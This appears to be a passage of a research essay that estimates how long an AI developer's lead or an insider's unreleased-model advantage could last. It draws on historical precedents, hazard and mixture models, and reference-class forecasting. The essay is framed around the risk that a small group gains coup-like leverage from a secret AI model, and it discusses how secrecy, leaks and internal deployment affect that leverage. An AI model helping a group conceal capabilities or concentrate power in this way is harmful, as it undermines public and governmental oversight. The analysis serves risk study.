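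The ranking of developers can be wrong for the same reason. In the public series, OpenAI led throughout the spring of 2026. But if the Mythos model that Anthropic's staff had from 24 February was about as capable as Fable 5, it was better than anything on sale until GPT-5.5 Pro came out 58 days later. Google's 22-day lead in 2025 may not have been real either, since OpenAI had announced o3 three months before Google's model appeared. If the o3 of December 2024 was as good as the version released in April 2025, OpenAI had the best model continuously from September 2024 until at least November 2025, unless Google also had something better in private.

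The error would grow if developers released less. If the leading companies kept all their new models for their own staff, open-weight developers would catch up with the last public model within a year or so. The measured lag would then fall to zero, however far ahead the insiders were.

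## What ended these advantages and why their durations differ

An AI developer's advantage can end when it releases the model to customers or when a competitor builds an equal one, and the developer controls only the first. Most of the older advantages could also end in more than one way. The table below gives the time from the start of each one to each of three possible endings. The start is when the holder first had the capability, except that ordinary products are measured from launch and ASML's machines from the first commercial chips.

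| Holder and advantage | Until someone else matched it | Until the public had it | Until it stopped giving leverage | What ended sole possession | Did outsiders know it existed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: atomic bomb | 4 years 1 month | Never | Disputed | Soviet research, helped by spies and a demonstration | Yes, after three weeks |
| Poland, then Britain: reading Enigma | 6 years 7 months | About 41 years | About 12 years | Poland told its allies | No |
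| GCHQ: public-key cryptography | 6 years 5 months | 6 years 5 months | GCHQ made little use of it | Independent discovery | No |
| IBM and the NSA: differential cryptanalysis | 14–16 years | About 16 years | Unknown | Independent discovery | No |
| BUSBY: a typical software flaw | Unknown | About 5 years | When users install a fix | Usually independent discovery | No |
| Renaissance: the Medallion fund | At least 36 years | At least 36 years | At least 36 years | Not ended | Yes, but not its methods |
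| Manufacturers: a new product, 1967–1986 | 3.4 years | At launch | Over 20 years for some brands | Imitation | Yes |
| ASML: EUV machines | At least 7 years | On sale, but not to China | At least 7 years | Not ended | Yes |
| OpenAI: GPT-4 | About 18 months | About 7 months | Unknown | Rivals' research after a demonstration | Yes, from its release |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | 58 days for a rough match, perhaps 171 for a full one | 105 days with hacking restricted, about 6 months for a near match | Unknown | Rivals' research | Yes, after six weeks |

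Six of the ten rows have no usable figure for the end of leverage, the ending that matters most to someone worried about coups. When forecasters quote a duration from history, it nearly always comes from one of the other two columns.

### How advantages end

Five causes account for most of the endings:

- **Independent discovery.** Academics worked out public-key cryptography without knowing that GCHQ had it.
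- **Theft or leaks.** Soviet agents copied details of the American bomb.
- **Imitation after a demonstration.** Rival developers trained reasoning models once OpenAI's o1 had shown that the approach worked.
- **Deliberate release.** Poland shared its Enigma methods because it expected a German invasion.
- **Obsolescence.** The German navy's fourth rotor shut Bletchley Park out of submarine messages for ten months, although the Germans had not learned the secret.

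Several causes often combine to end an advantage. This happened with the Soviet bomb, so the date of the first Soviet test doesn't show how long the project would have taken without spies.

Only the BUSBY records include counts of causes for a large set of cases. Ablon and Bogart could establish how the advantage ended for 104 flaws. Outsiders' disclosures account for 72% of these, code revisions for 20% and BUSBY's own disclosures for 8%. These figures exclude theft.

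### Adding up the causes

Medical statisticians often deal with several causes at once, since a patient with diabetes may develop kidney failure or die of something else first. Each cause has its own hazard rate, and the total hazard is their sum, as *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality* explains:

*h* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₖ

Suppose the advantage from an unreleased AI model can end in three ways, with invented annual hazards of 0.6 for rivals' own research, 0.2 for theft or leaks, and 1.2 for the developer's decision to release the model.

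| Situation | Rivals' research | Theft or leaks | Release | Total hazard | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three causes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 months |
| Perfect security | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.6 months |
| No release | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 10.4 months |
| No release and perfect security | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 13.9 months |

In this example, perfect security extends the advantage by only about two weeks if the developer is likely to release the model soon, but by three and a half months if it never will. A developer that stops releasing its best models therefore has more reason to protect them. Past releases are a poor guide to how long such a developer's advantage would last, because with all three causes present, release ends 60% of the advantages, usually before anyone can observe how long rivals would have taken to catch up.

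The calculation assumes that removing one cause leaves the others unchanged. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* warns that this assumption is often unreasonable in medicine, and it is probably wrong for AI too. Competitors can't distill a model that nobody outside can use, and they may not know what it can do. Ending releases would therefore also slow competitors' research, and the advantage would last longer than the table suggests. But an unreleased model would also be a more valuable target for spies, and some employees might leak information because they object to the secrecy.

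### What the long advantages had in common

Every hidden advantage in the table outlasted every publicly known one that has ended. This is weaker evidence for secrecy than it looks, because nearly all the hidden cases come from cryptography and computer security, and two of them date from a time when few outsiders studied cryptography. GCHQ's version of RSA was just as hidden as the general idea behind it, but that advantage lasted only three years and four months. Secrecy prevents imitation, but it doesn't stop people who are already working on the same problem.

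An advantage tends to end sooner when more rivals are trying to match it. If each of *n* rivals works independently and has a hazard *h* of succeeding, the hazard that at least one succeeds is *nh*. If one rival would take five years on average, the first of five such rivals would succeed after an average of one year. Differential cryptanalysis seems to fit this pattern, because outsiders found it only after more academics had taken up the subject.

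Scarce physical inputs explain why ASML has stayed ahead even though everyone knows what it makes. They also helped delay the Soviet bomb, though by less than American analysts expected. Long practice can also prolong a lead. In discussing how firms cut their costs as they gain experience, Kellogg Insight's *Remaining the Market Leader* (2011) described how Intel had dominated the microchip market for decades despite AMD's efforts to catch up. Intel later lost its manufacturing lead to Taiwan's TSMC despite its experience.

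Medallion had no scarce machine, and its success was famous. Its methods were secret, however, and Renaissance kept replacing them.

Some advantages also survive because using them reveals little. IBM could strengthen a cipher without showing why it was strong, whereas acting on Bletchley Park's decrypts required cover stories. A trader reveals something with each purchase, and a hacker who breaks into a network may leave traces that lead its owner to the flaw the hacker used.

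An insider AI advantage has some of these features, depending on who the outsiders are and what the insiders do with the model.

| Feature of long advantages | Does an insider AI advantage have it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden existence | Partly | Outsiders assume that unreleased models exist but don't know what they can do |
| Few capable rivals | Not among leading developers | Several well-funded companies are building similar models |
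| Scarce physical inputs | Only against outsiders who lack advanced chips | The leading American developers can all buy them |
| Little need to reveal it by using it | Yes for research, no for sales or open threats | Research stays inside the company, but customers can study a product |

Secrecy may become more important to how long an advantage lasts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that it may be especially difficult to assess the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models and the harm that could result if someone stole them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a developer may also use a model only internally for its whole life. Such a model would be more like GCHQ's early cryptography than like GPT-4, because the developer would never release it.

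### Whether secret leverage is usually short-lived

If secrets come out quickly, a small group with a secret AI model would have little time to exploit it. The lawyer Peter Swire argues in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that intelligence agencies could once expect to keep many secrets for 25 years or more, but important ones may now come out within months or a few years. His reasons include contractors with little loyalty to an agency, the ease of publishing files online, and a shift from listening to radio signals to breaking into computers, which the target may detect.

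Swire also compares attitudes to Edward Snowden, the contractor who revealed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013. Nobody he spoke to in the intelligence community considered Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that over 90% of its employees would. AI developers hire from the Silicon Valley workforce. Still, Swire supports the claim with examples and trends rather than measured durations. The most famous leaks also exposed conduct that the leakers thought was wrong, and an employee may feel less urge to expose a useful training method.

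Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on leaks. If *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a year, the chance that it has leaked after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders exposed after about 6, 25 and 6 years. The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. For a secret that 5,000 people know, the lowest estimate gives a 2% chance of a leak within a year and the highest gives 51%, a range too wide for forecasting. Using only secrets that leaked makes people seem less discreet than they are. Grimes partly offset this by assuming that very many people knew each secret, including all 30,000 NSA staff in the Snowden case. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which ended most of the technical secrets in the table.

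The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it, as *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains. By that test, AI secrets are more likely to reach a competitor than a newspaper, because a researcher may get a large pay rise for taking know-how to another company but may lose a career by publishing it. The secret could therefore lose its value long before the public hears of it.

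BUSBY's records are the best available base rate for technical secrets because they include failures as well as successes. Adding code revisions and BUSBY's own disclosures in proportion to the 14.5% annual hazard of rediscovery brings the total hazard to about 20% a year. At that rate, 18% of flaws are lost within a year and 63% within five. This estimate is rough, partly because it ignores flaws whose fate was uncertain. But it suggests that a secret flaw usually lasts for years, long enough for a hacker who needs a week.

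Secrecy limits what the holder can do in that time, though. A holder who wants to coerce others has to reveal the capability, which encourages rivals to copy it. A holder who keeps it secret can still steal data, trade or do research, so a secret advantage may have fewer uses but still last a long time.

Sharing an advantage with a few chosen partners can also create a new kind of leverage. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argues that by giving Mythos to selected organisations, Anthropic gained the power to decide who could prepare their defences. Anthropic's sole possession ended after six weeks, but it still controlled access.

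The cases suggest that an advantage seldom lasts more than a few years if outsiders know about it, have the means to copy it and want to. It may last only weeks or months when several rivals are already building the same thing. The cases don't support a more general rule that secret leverage is short-lived.

### Biases in the historical record

Secrets that nobody has discovered are missing from the record. They probably last longer than average, because a secret that comes out early has more time to be recorded, so the record makes hidden advantages look shorter than they are. If GCHQ had never published Ellis's account, its six-year lead would not be in the table.

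Famous cases, such as Medallion and ASML, make advantages look longer than they usually are, partly because people have more time to notice a long advantage. GPT-4's lead was one of 17 completed leads in the AI index (6%), but it covered 31% of the days, so a day picked at random was far more likely to fall within it than its share of the leads suggests. With a constant hazard, advantages under way at a random moment last twice as long, on average, as advantages in general.

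Dropping unfinished cases makes advantages look too short. Without Medallion and ASML, the longest time to a match in the table would be 16 years instead of at least 36. Recording an unfinished case as "at least" its length so far removes this bias but not the previous one, because the forecaster still chose a case that had lasted.

Related cases do not push the average in a known direction, but they make it look more certain than it is. The 17 AI leads involved a handful of companies during one investment boom, and five of Bostrom's six technology races involved the same two superpowers working on bombs or rockets that shared much of their engineering. If every pair of *n* cases has a correlation *ρ*, they carry about as much information about the average as

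*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the 17 leads are worth about three.

These biases push in opposite directions but won't necessarily cancel out, because missing secrets mainly affect the cryptography cases, while fame mainly affects the trading and industrial ones.

### Why an AI advantage might outlast the precedents

Most of the precedents gave their holders one narrow ability. A software maker can end a hacker's advantage by fixing a flaw, but no single fix would end the advantage of a company whose model can also design chips, trade shares and write persuasive messages. This breadth is good protection against obsolescence, but a rival with an equally general model would match all of these abilities at about the same time.

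Self-improvement is a more serious reason to expect a longer advantage. An AI model may help its developer build a better model, whereas a secret cipher did not help GCHQ invent the next one. Even if the precedents give the right number of months, they could also understate how much progress the lead represents. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024. At that pace, a three-month lead equals almost six months of progress at the earlier rate.

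Developers would then have strong reasons to keep their best models internal. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer when asked specifically whether developers would release models that could speed up AI research. Of these, ten expected developers to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or other circumstances.

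The most common reason for expecting secrecy, mentioned in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Another, mentioned in 10, was that computing power is scarce and chips that serve customers can't also run experiments. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample is small and far from random, but the reasons are plausible. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that a company can give an internal model access to sensitive data and systems that it would not expose to outsiders.

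AI could also help its owners keep the secret, which none of the earlier advantages could do for their holders. If models did most of the research, fewer people would need to know the secret. With Grimes's highest estimate, reducing the number who know from 5,000 to 200 cuts the chance of a leak within a year from 51% to about 5%. Models might also watch for intruders and find weaknesses in the company's security, although thieves could use AI too.

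### Why it might be shorter

The United States had one serious rival for the bomb, and GCHQ had none that it knew of. Leading AI developers have several rivals that already have skilled staff, large budgets and many of the same methods. The holders in some of the older precedents therefore started from a much easier position. Staff also move between AI companies more freely than they could between American and Soviet laboratories. In three of the interviews by Field and colleagues, participants said that such moves, espionage and parallel discovery would make it very hard to keep a secret for long.

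A government could also take the advantage away. Official intervention came up as a possibility in seven interviews, and one researcher at a leading developer expected the FBI to raid a company that tried to keep such a model to itself. None of the cases in the table ended like that, partly because governments held several of the advantages themselves. In a comment on Katja Grace's reading-group post, Christiano thought an economically dominant AI company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. Grace observed there that even if the United States could have used its early bombs to dominate the world, a small group within the project could hardly have done so. Confiscation would end the company's advantage but give it to officials.

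Commercial pressure to release is the most immediate reason to expect a short advantage. Developers' need for revenue and investment came up in ten of the interviews. A start-up founder estimated that continued development would cost each company another $20 billion a year and said that "holding a model back is expensive." GCHQ, by contrast, never had to sell its cryptography to pay for more research.

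But a developer can earn money without selling its best model. One of the PhD students interviewed expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and use it to train cheaper models to sell. Customers would get regular improvements, while the company's staff would still have a better model.

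## How well forecasts from precedents have done

Forecasting from past cases has worked fairly well for construction budgets, the outcomes of disputes and short-term political questions. None of this evidence concerns how long a secret technological lead lasts. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress.

### Budgets for roads and railways

The largest body of evidence comes from building projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, the specialist Kahneman recommends, turned the outside view into a routine called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps: find a class of similar finished projects, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in it.

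On average, railways cost 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. For Britain's transport department, Flyvbjerg and a consultancy compiled the records of 172 finished road projects and found that 80% of them had overrun by 32% or less. A planner willing to accept a 20% risk of overrunning should therefore add 32% to the estimate for a new road, and one willing to accept a 50% risk should add 15%.

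Britain made the method compulsory in 2003, and Park (2021) checked the results in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. The 39 British transport projects in the study cost an average of 5% more than budgeted, compared with an average overrun of 38% in an earlier government review of 50 large public projects. The government had aimed for half of its projects to finish within budget, and 62% did. In the United States, which did not use the method, the target was 70%, but only 53% of 68 projects met their budgets.

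The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the benefit, because the earlier review covered public projects in general, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which tend to overrun less. If a road would normally cost 20.4% more than its estimate and the planner has already added 15%, the remaining overrun is

1.204 / 1.15 − 1 ≈ 4.7%

Park's 35 British roads also averaged 4.7%. The method seems to have had about the same effect as adding 15% to every budget. That is useful, but it didn't help planners tell good projects from bad ones. Individual results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. Park also had to leave out cancelled projects, which may have been the worst.

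*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers on the method and found mostly positive results. In one comparison, the method beat other techniques only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. A study of 52 projects found that narrower classes gave more accurate forecasts but contained fewer cases, which made the results less reliable. The method could add little to the Icelandic road authority's forecasts, which were already good. For 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall gain.

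Forecasting how long an insider AI advantage lasts is very different from forecasting the cost of a road. A transport department can look up the final cost of 172 roads, but only three unreleased AI models have known dates for both the start and the end of the period when only insiders could use them. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any precedent. Forecasters can still use precedents to correct a consistent bias. If those who hold an advantage regularly overestimate their leads, past cases could show by how much, although individual forecasts would still be uncertain.

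### Eight disputes and their analogies

Historical arguments about AI usually rest on a few loosely similar cases, and one experiment tested that kind of reasoning. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover of a telephone company and one country's threat to bomb its neighbour's new dam. The researchers disguised the conflicts where necessary and gave the experts three to six possible outcomes to choose from for each.

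Some experts simply made a prediction. Others first listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each for similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which of the listed outcomes it matched. The researchers then ignored the experts' own predictions and took the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. A 2004 draft, Green and Armstrong (2004), breaks down the results:

| Basis of the forecast | Correct | Number of forecasts |
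|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% | – |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% | 97 |
| Experts who thought of only one analogy | 38% | 53 |
| Experts who thought of two or more | 56% | 44 |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

The rule also did better than the experts who supplied the analogies. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted the analogies that expert had listed. The experts were right in 25% of these cases, while the rule would have been right in 45%. Years of experience in managing conflicts didn't improve the forecasts.

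These results are encouraging but uncertain. Accuracy with analogies ranged from 8% for the telephone takeover to 92% for the dam, so a different set of eight conflicts could have produced a different average. Green and Armstrong did not assign the experts to groups at random, and experts willing to do the extra work of listing analogies may have been better forecasters anyway. The 60% figure, which people quote most readily, comes from only 23 forecasts.

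Forecasts based on an expert's closest analogy were 46% accurate, compared with 40% when the researchers counted each of the expert's analogies as a vote. This complicates the usual advice to consult many precedents. Thinking of several cases seems to have helped experts find a good match, but counting the poor matches as well did not help.

Like the AI question, the task relied on a few varied cases chosen from memory. But the experts chose what would happen from a list of answers, rather than estimating how long something would last. Many also had personal experience of a similar dispute, whereas hardly anyone has experienced a secret technological lead, and those who have may not be free to describe it.

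### An hour of training

A larger and better-controlled experiment took place between 2011 and 2015, in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. One competitor, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers to estimate the probabilities of political and economic events, such as Russia testing a long-range missile by a certain date. It randomly assigned them to a control group or to training that took less than an hour. The training taught them to look for comparison classes (another name for reference classes), average independent estimates, update on new evidence and watch for common biases.

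The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. For a yes-or-no event that does happen, a forecaster who gave it probability *p* scores

2(1 − *p*)²

and lower is better. Trained forecasters' scores were better than the control group's by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in the four years. These gains are real but small. For an event that happens, a 10% improvement is about the difference between having said 60% and having said 62%.

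It is less clear that comparison classes were responsible. In the first year, another group was trained to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. Its scores improved by 11%, as much as those of the group that learned about base rates. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in a forecast. Comparison classes were the only principle with a statistically significant link to better accuracy. However, forecasters chose when to use them, and may have done so mainly on questions that good records made easier to forecast.

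Answering tournament questions is the closest of the three tasks in form to forecasting an insider AI advantage. "Will another developer release a model that matches this one by June?" could have been a tournament question. But tournament questions had public answers within months, so forecasters could check their accuracy, whereas they might never learn that a secret lead had ended.

### Forecasts about AI itself

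Recent studies have scored forecasts about AI, but not forecasts of how long anyone's lead would last. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022, some of them experts in the subject and others superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). The two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general.

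According to the institute's own summary in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups' forecasts were too low on the MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading) benchmarks.

Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey was meant to track a view of the future in which AI automates AI research. People drawn to such a survey may have already expected fast progress, and one year is easier to forecast than three.

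The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier. This revision is in the same direction as the earlier errors, but it doesn't show that the new forecasts are right.

None of these studies compared people who used base rates with people who didn't, so they can't show that base rates caused the underestimates. They do suggest a way for a forecast of catch-up time to go wrong. If an outsider is *g* points behind on some test and gains *r* points a month, it reaches the leader's present level after

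*g* / *r* months

Suppose the gap is six points. A forecaster who expects outsiders to gain one point a month will predict a six-month lead, but if outsiders actually gain two, the lead will last only three months. This kind of error could help explain why Anthropic's Logan Graham overestimated how long rivals would need to match Mythos. But this calculation applies to one fixed model. Faster progress may also help the leader build its next model sooner, so underestimating progress doesn't necessarily make forecasts of a developer's overall lead too long.

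### Reference class tennis

Experiments can show that reference classes improve forecasts on average, but not which class suits a new technology, or whether any does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, calls many arguments about this "reference class tennis", in which each side favours a class that supports its own conclusion and speaks as if naming it should end the discussion.

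Yudkowsky's main objection is that if a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, comparing them is only an analogy and doesn't deserve the authority of the outside view. He says the experiments that support the method all involve predicting another case of the same kind. For example, someone can predict how late this year's Christmas presents will be from how late they were in previous years.

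By this standard, Claude Mythos Preview fits well with the models that led Epoch AI's index before it. A similar company built it by similar methods, and rivals were close behind. The main difference was that Anthropic withheld it. Mythos fits badly with the superpower races for bombs and rockets, which had much more in common with one another than with a private company's software.

But a class can also pass Yudkowsky's test just because its members have so little in common. An unreleased AI model would not stand out in a class of a cipher machine, a hedge fund and a way of printing chips, but their advantages lasted such different lengths of time that they are little help with a forecast. A useful class needs members that resemble the new case and have outcomes fairly similar to one another.

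In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about AI, the economist Robin Hanson compared AI with earlier jumps in economic growth, such as those that followed farming and industry. He preferred generalisations that had already worked on other cases to new theories about how an AI might improve itself. This is a sensible precaution, because a detailed theory can be persuasive without having been tested. The weakness of his approach is that a forecaster still has to decide whether AI belongs in the same class as farming and industry, and counting past cases can't settle that.

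Other people have objected to Yudkowsky's standard in online discussions. One objection is that similarity is a matter of degree, since even this Christmas is not a random draw from past Christmases. Another is that the questions in forecasting tournaments also belonged to many possible classes, yet good forecasters chose well among them. A third is that setting precedents aside to reason about the details also classifies AI, as a problem on which experience with similar cases is no help, and that this claim needs evidence too.

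### Whether to drop the term

Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the words "outside view" because of a related worry. He argued that the experiments support using reference classes, but that people were treating this as support for other methods the experiments had never tested. He listed practices that people call the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting any claim that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared both on this list and on his list of things people call the inside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class.

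A critic replied that speakers usually make clear which method they mean, and that most of the listed methods have in common that they rely on statistics or past cases instead of a causal model. He thought the word "the" did more harm, because "the outside view" implies that there is only one. Yudkowsky doubted that a ban would work, since people would relabel what they were doing as reference class forecasting. Kokotajlo answered that the longer name would still be an improvement, because listeners would be more likely to ask which class the speaker used and why.

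Someone forecasting an AI lead might shorten any estimate that comes from whoever holds the lead, because Groves, Graham and perhaps ASML's chief executive overestimated how long rivals would take. This is reference class forecasting if the forecaster collects many such estimates and measures their average error, but it is a guess, possibly a good one, if the forecaster remembers these three and takes off a third because it feels right.

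David Manheim, who has competed as a superforecaster, argues in *Multitudinous outside views* that every reference class depends on a prior model of what matters. The most relevant class for estimating how long Kim Jong Un will live may be dictators of small nuclear states who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is the only member of that class.

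Like Kahneman, Manheim recommends using several reference classes. Readers of his essay pointed out that deciding how much weight to give each one is the harder problem. He replied that a good causal model often makes the choice of class less important. For a share price, he would start with the theory that prices move at random and use past data only to estimate how much they move. For an AI lead, the equivalent is to model the separate ways it can end and look for precedents for each.

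### A procedure for choosing classes

These arguments and experiments suggest a five-step procedure. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but each step guards against an error that forecasters have made.

1. **Fix the end point first.** Name the outsider, the test, the pass mark and the starting date. For Mythos, the end point could be the first day on which any other developer's model completes AISI's 32-step simulated attack in at least half of 50 attempts, counting from 24 February 2026. The number of attempts matters. A model that succeeds half the time on average has a 17% chance of managing three or fewer successes in ten attempts, but only about a 0.3% chance of managing 15 or fewer in 50.

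2. **Write the inclusion rules before looking at durations.** Otherwise it is easy to find reasons to leave out inconvenient cases. A rule that admitted every technology the superpowers raced to acquire would have put the crewed Moon landing on Bostrom's list. For insider AI, the rule might be every model that a leading developer's staff have used since 2023 before outsiders could. Forecasters who already know the famous cases can ask someone else to write the rule, or use records that somebody kept for another purpose, as RAND did with BUSBY's exploits.

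3. **List all the members.** This includes cases that haven't ended and cases with missing dates. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* calls the search for good projects with valid data the hardest and slowest part of the work. For AI, the list will consist mostly of blanks until developers disclose when their staff first used each model, including models they never released. A forecaster should leave those blanks visible.

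4. **Use several classes and keep their results separate.** The typical figures are about seven weeks for one AI model's time at the top, 4 to 10 months for open-weight models to catch up on most recent estimates, 3.4 years for rivals to enter the market for an ordinary product, and five years for outsiders to disclose a secret software flaw. Their average is a little over two years, which describes none of them. It is more useful to ask why they disagree. One likely reason is how close the outsiders already were, so the forecaster's next task is to find out how close the rivals are and what they know.

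5. **Record in advance what would change the weights.** A forecaster might decide to rely less on public AI leads, and more on secret cryptography, if a leading developer goes a year without releasing its best model. New export controls that cut a rival off from advanced chips would be a reason to give ASML's record more weight for that rival. Writing these conditions down makes it harder to switch classes later just because the answer is unwelcome. The forecaster should also write down a probability and a date, such as a 70% chance that the advantage will have ended by 1 June, so that someone can score the forecast.

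## Weighing the precedents when the technology may be unprecedented

A forecaster who can't tell which class of precedents an insider AI advantage will resemble can give each class a weight, equal to the probability that the new case will behave like members of that class. The forecaster can then use these weights to average the advantage's chances of survival across the classes, rather than picking one class or averaging durations. Statisticians call the result a mixture.

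### A forecast from three classes

Suppose the question is how long another developer will take to build an equal model. The durations below come from the cases already described, and each class has a constant hazard. The weights are invented for illustration.

| Class | Typical duration | Hazard per year | Weight | Chance of lasting 1 year | Chance of lasting 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent AI catch-up | Median 4 months | 2.08 | 0.7 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
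| Weapons | Median 4 years | 0.173 | 0.2 | 84% | 59% |
| Hidden secrets | Mean 6.9 years | 0.145 | 0.1 | 87% | 65% |
| Mixture | Median 6.5 months | 1.50 at the start | 1 | 34% | 18.5% |

The chance that the advantage lasts at least *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = 0.7e^(−2.08*t*) + 0.2e^(−0.173*t*) + 0.1e^(−0.145*t*)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such advantages, about 700 behave like recent AI leads, 200 like weapons leads, and 100 like hidden secrets. After one year, only 88 of the first group survive, along with 168 of the second and 87 of the third, or about 34% of the total. The median advantage lasts 6.5 months, but the mean is about 26 months because the slow classes contribute a long tail.

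A forecaster who thought AI was becoming more like a weapons programme might choose weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 instead. With the same historical records, the chance of the advantage lasting one year then rises to 63% and the chance of it lasting three years rises to 43%, with a median of about 25 months.

If the median for recent AI is seven months instead of four, the first forecast's chance that a lead lasts one year rises from 34% to 47%, but its chance that a lead lasts three years rises only to 20%. Almost no AI lead lasts three years on either assumption, so the three-year chance is roughly 0.6 times the combined weight of weapons and hidden secrets. It therefore makes sense to study AI release dates closely when the concern is the next few months, and to spend more effort on the weights given to the precedents when it is the next few years.

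Averaging the hazards first and then treating the average as constant would understate the chance that an advantage lasts. The average hazard is 1.50 a year, which implies only a 1% chance of lasting three years, compared with 18.5% from the mixture. Averaging treats every advantage as moderately fragile, whereas the forecaster believes that most are very fragile and a few are durable.

Even the correct calculation combines durations that end at different events. The 6.9 years for hidden secrets runs until public disclosure, so it is probably too long for forecasting when a rival catches up.

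### How a year of survival changes the forecast

If the advantage is still intact after a year, the forecaster has learned something about which class it belongs to. Bayes' rule gives the new weight for recent AI:

(0.7 × 0.125) / 0.342 ≈ 0.26

The weight for weapons rises to 0.49 and the weight for hidden secrets to 0.25. The chance that the advantage lasts another two years is now 0.185 / 0.342, or about 54%, compared with a 23% chance of lasting two years at the start.

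| Age of the advantage | Share still intact | Weight on recent AI | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 70% | 1.50 |
| 6 months | 52% | 47% | 1.07 |
| 1 year | 34% | 26% | 0.65 |
| 2 years | 23% | 5% | 0.26 |
| 3 years | 18.5% | 0.7% | 0.18 |

The hazard in the last column falls even though each class has a constant hazard and no individual advantage becomes safer with age. The fragile advantages disappear early, so the longer an advantage survives, the more weight the forecaster gives to the durable classes and the lower the hazard they estimate.

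The two forecasters' estimates also move closer when the advantage survives. The forecaster who started with the higher weight on weapons then gives a 68% chance of two more years, and the other gives 54%. Their initial chances of it lasting three years were 43% and 18.5%, which are much further apart in relative terms.

Assuming a constant hazard probably makes this update too small. AI leads have varied less in length than they would under a constant hazard, and even GPT-4's unusually long lead lasted just under a year. If only 2% of advantages in the recent AI class lasted a year, instead of 12.5%, the weight on that class after an advantage had survived a year would drop to about 5%.

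The update also requires knowing that the advantage has survived. If a rival matches an unreleased model but doesn't announce it, outsiders may wrongly conclude that the leader is still alone. A year without news of a match is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting lead than a year in which independent testers had access to rivals' internal models and found no match.

### A class for "unlike any precedent"

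The three weights add up to 1, which leaves no room for the possibility that none of the classes applies. Suppose the forecaster gives 20% to a fourth class called "unlike any precedent" and reduces the other weights proportionally. If *q* is the chance that an advantage in this class lasts three years, the overall chance is

0.8 × 0.185 + 0.2*q*

This comes to 15% if *q* is 0 and 35% if *q* is 1. The new class therefore adds 20 percentage points of uncertainty without favouring a longer duration. A novel technology could spread unusually quickly, for instance if AI models made it easy to work out how a competitor's model was built.

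An inside-view model can narrow that range by describing how the unprecedented case might unfold. Suppose, in another invented example, that two outcomes are equally likely. In one, AI helps every developer catch up, and the median advantage lasts two months. In the other, the leader pulls away and the hazard falls to 0.1 a year. An advantage in the new class would then have a 46% chance of lasting one year and a 37% chance of lasting three.

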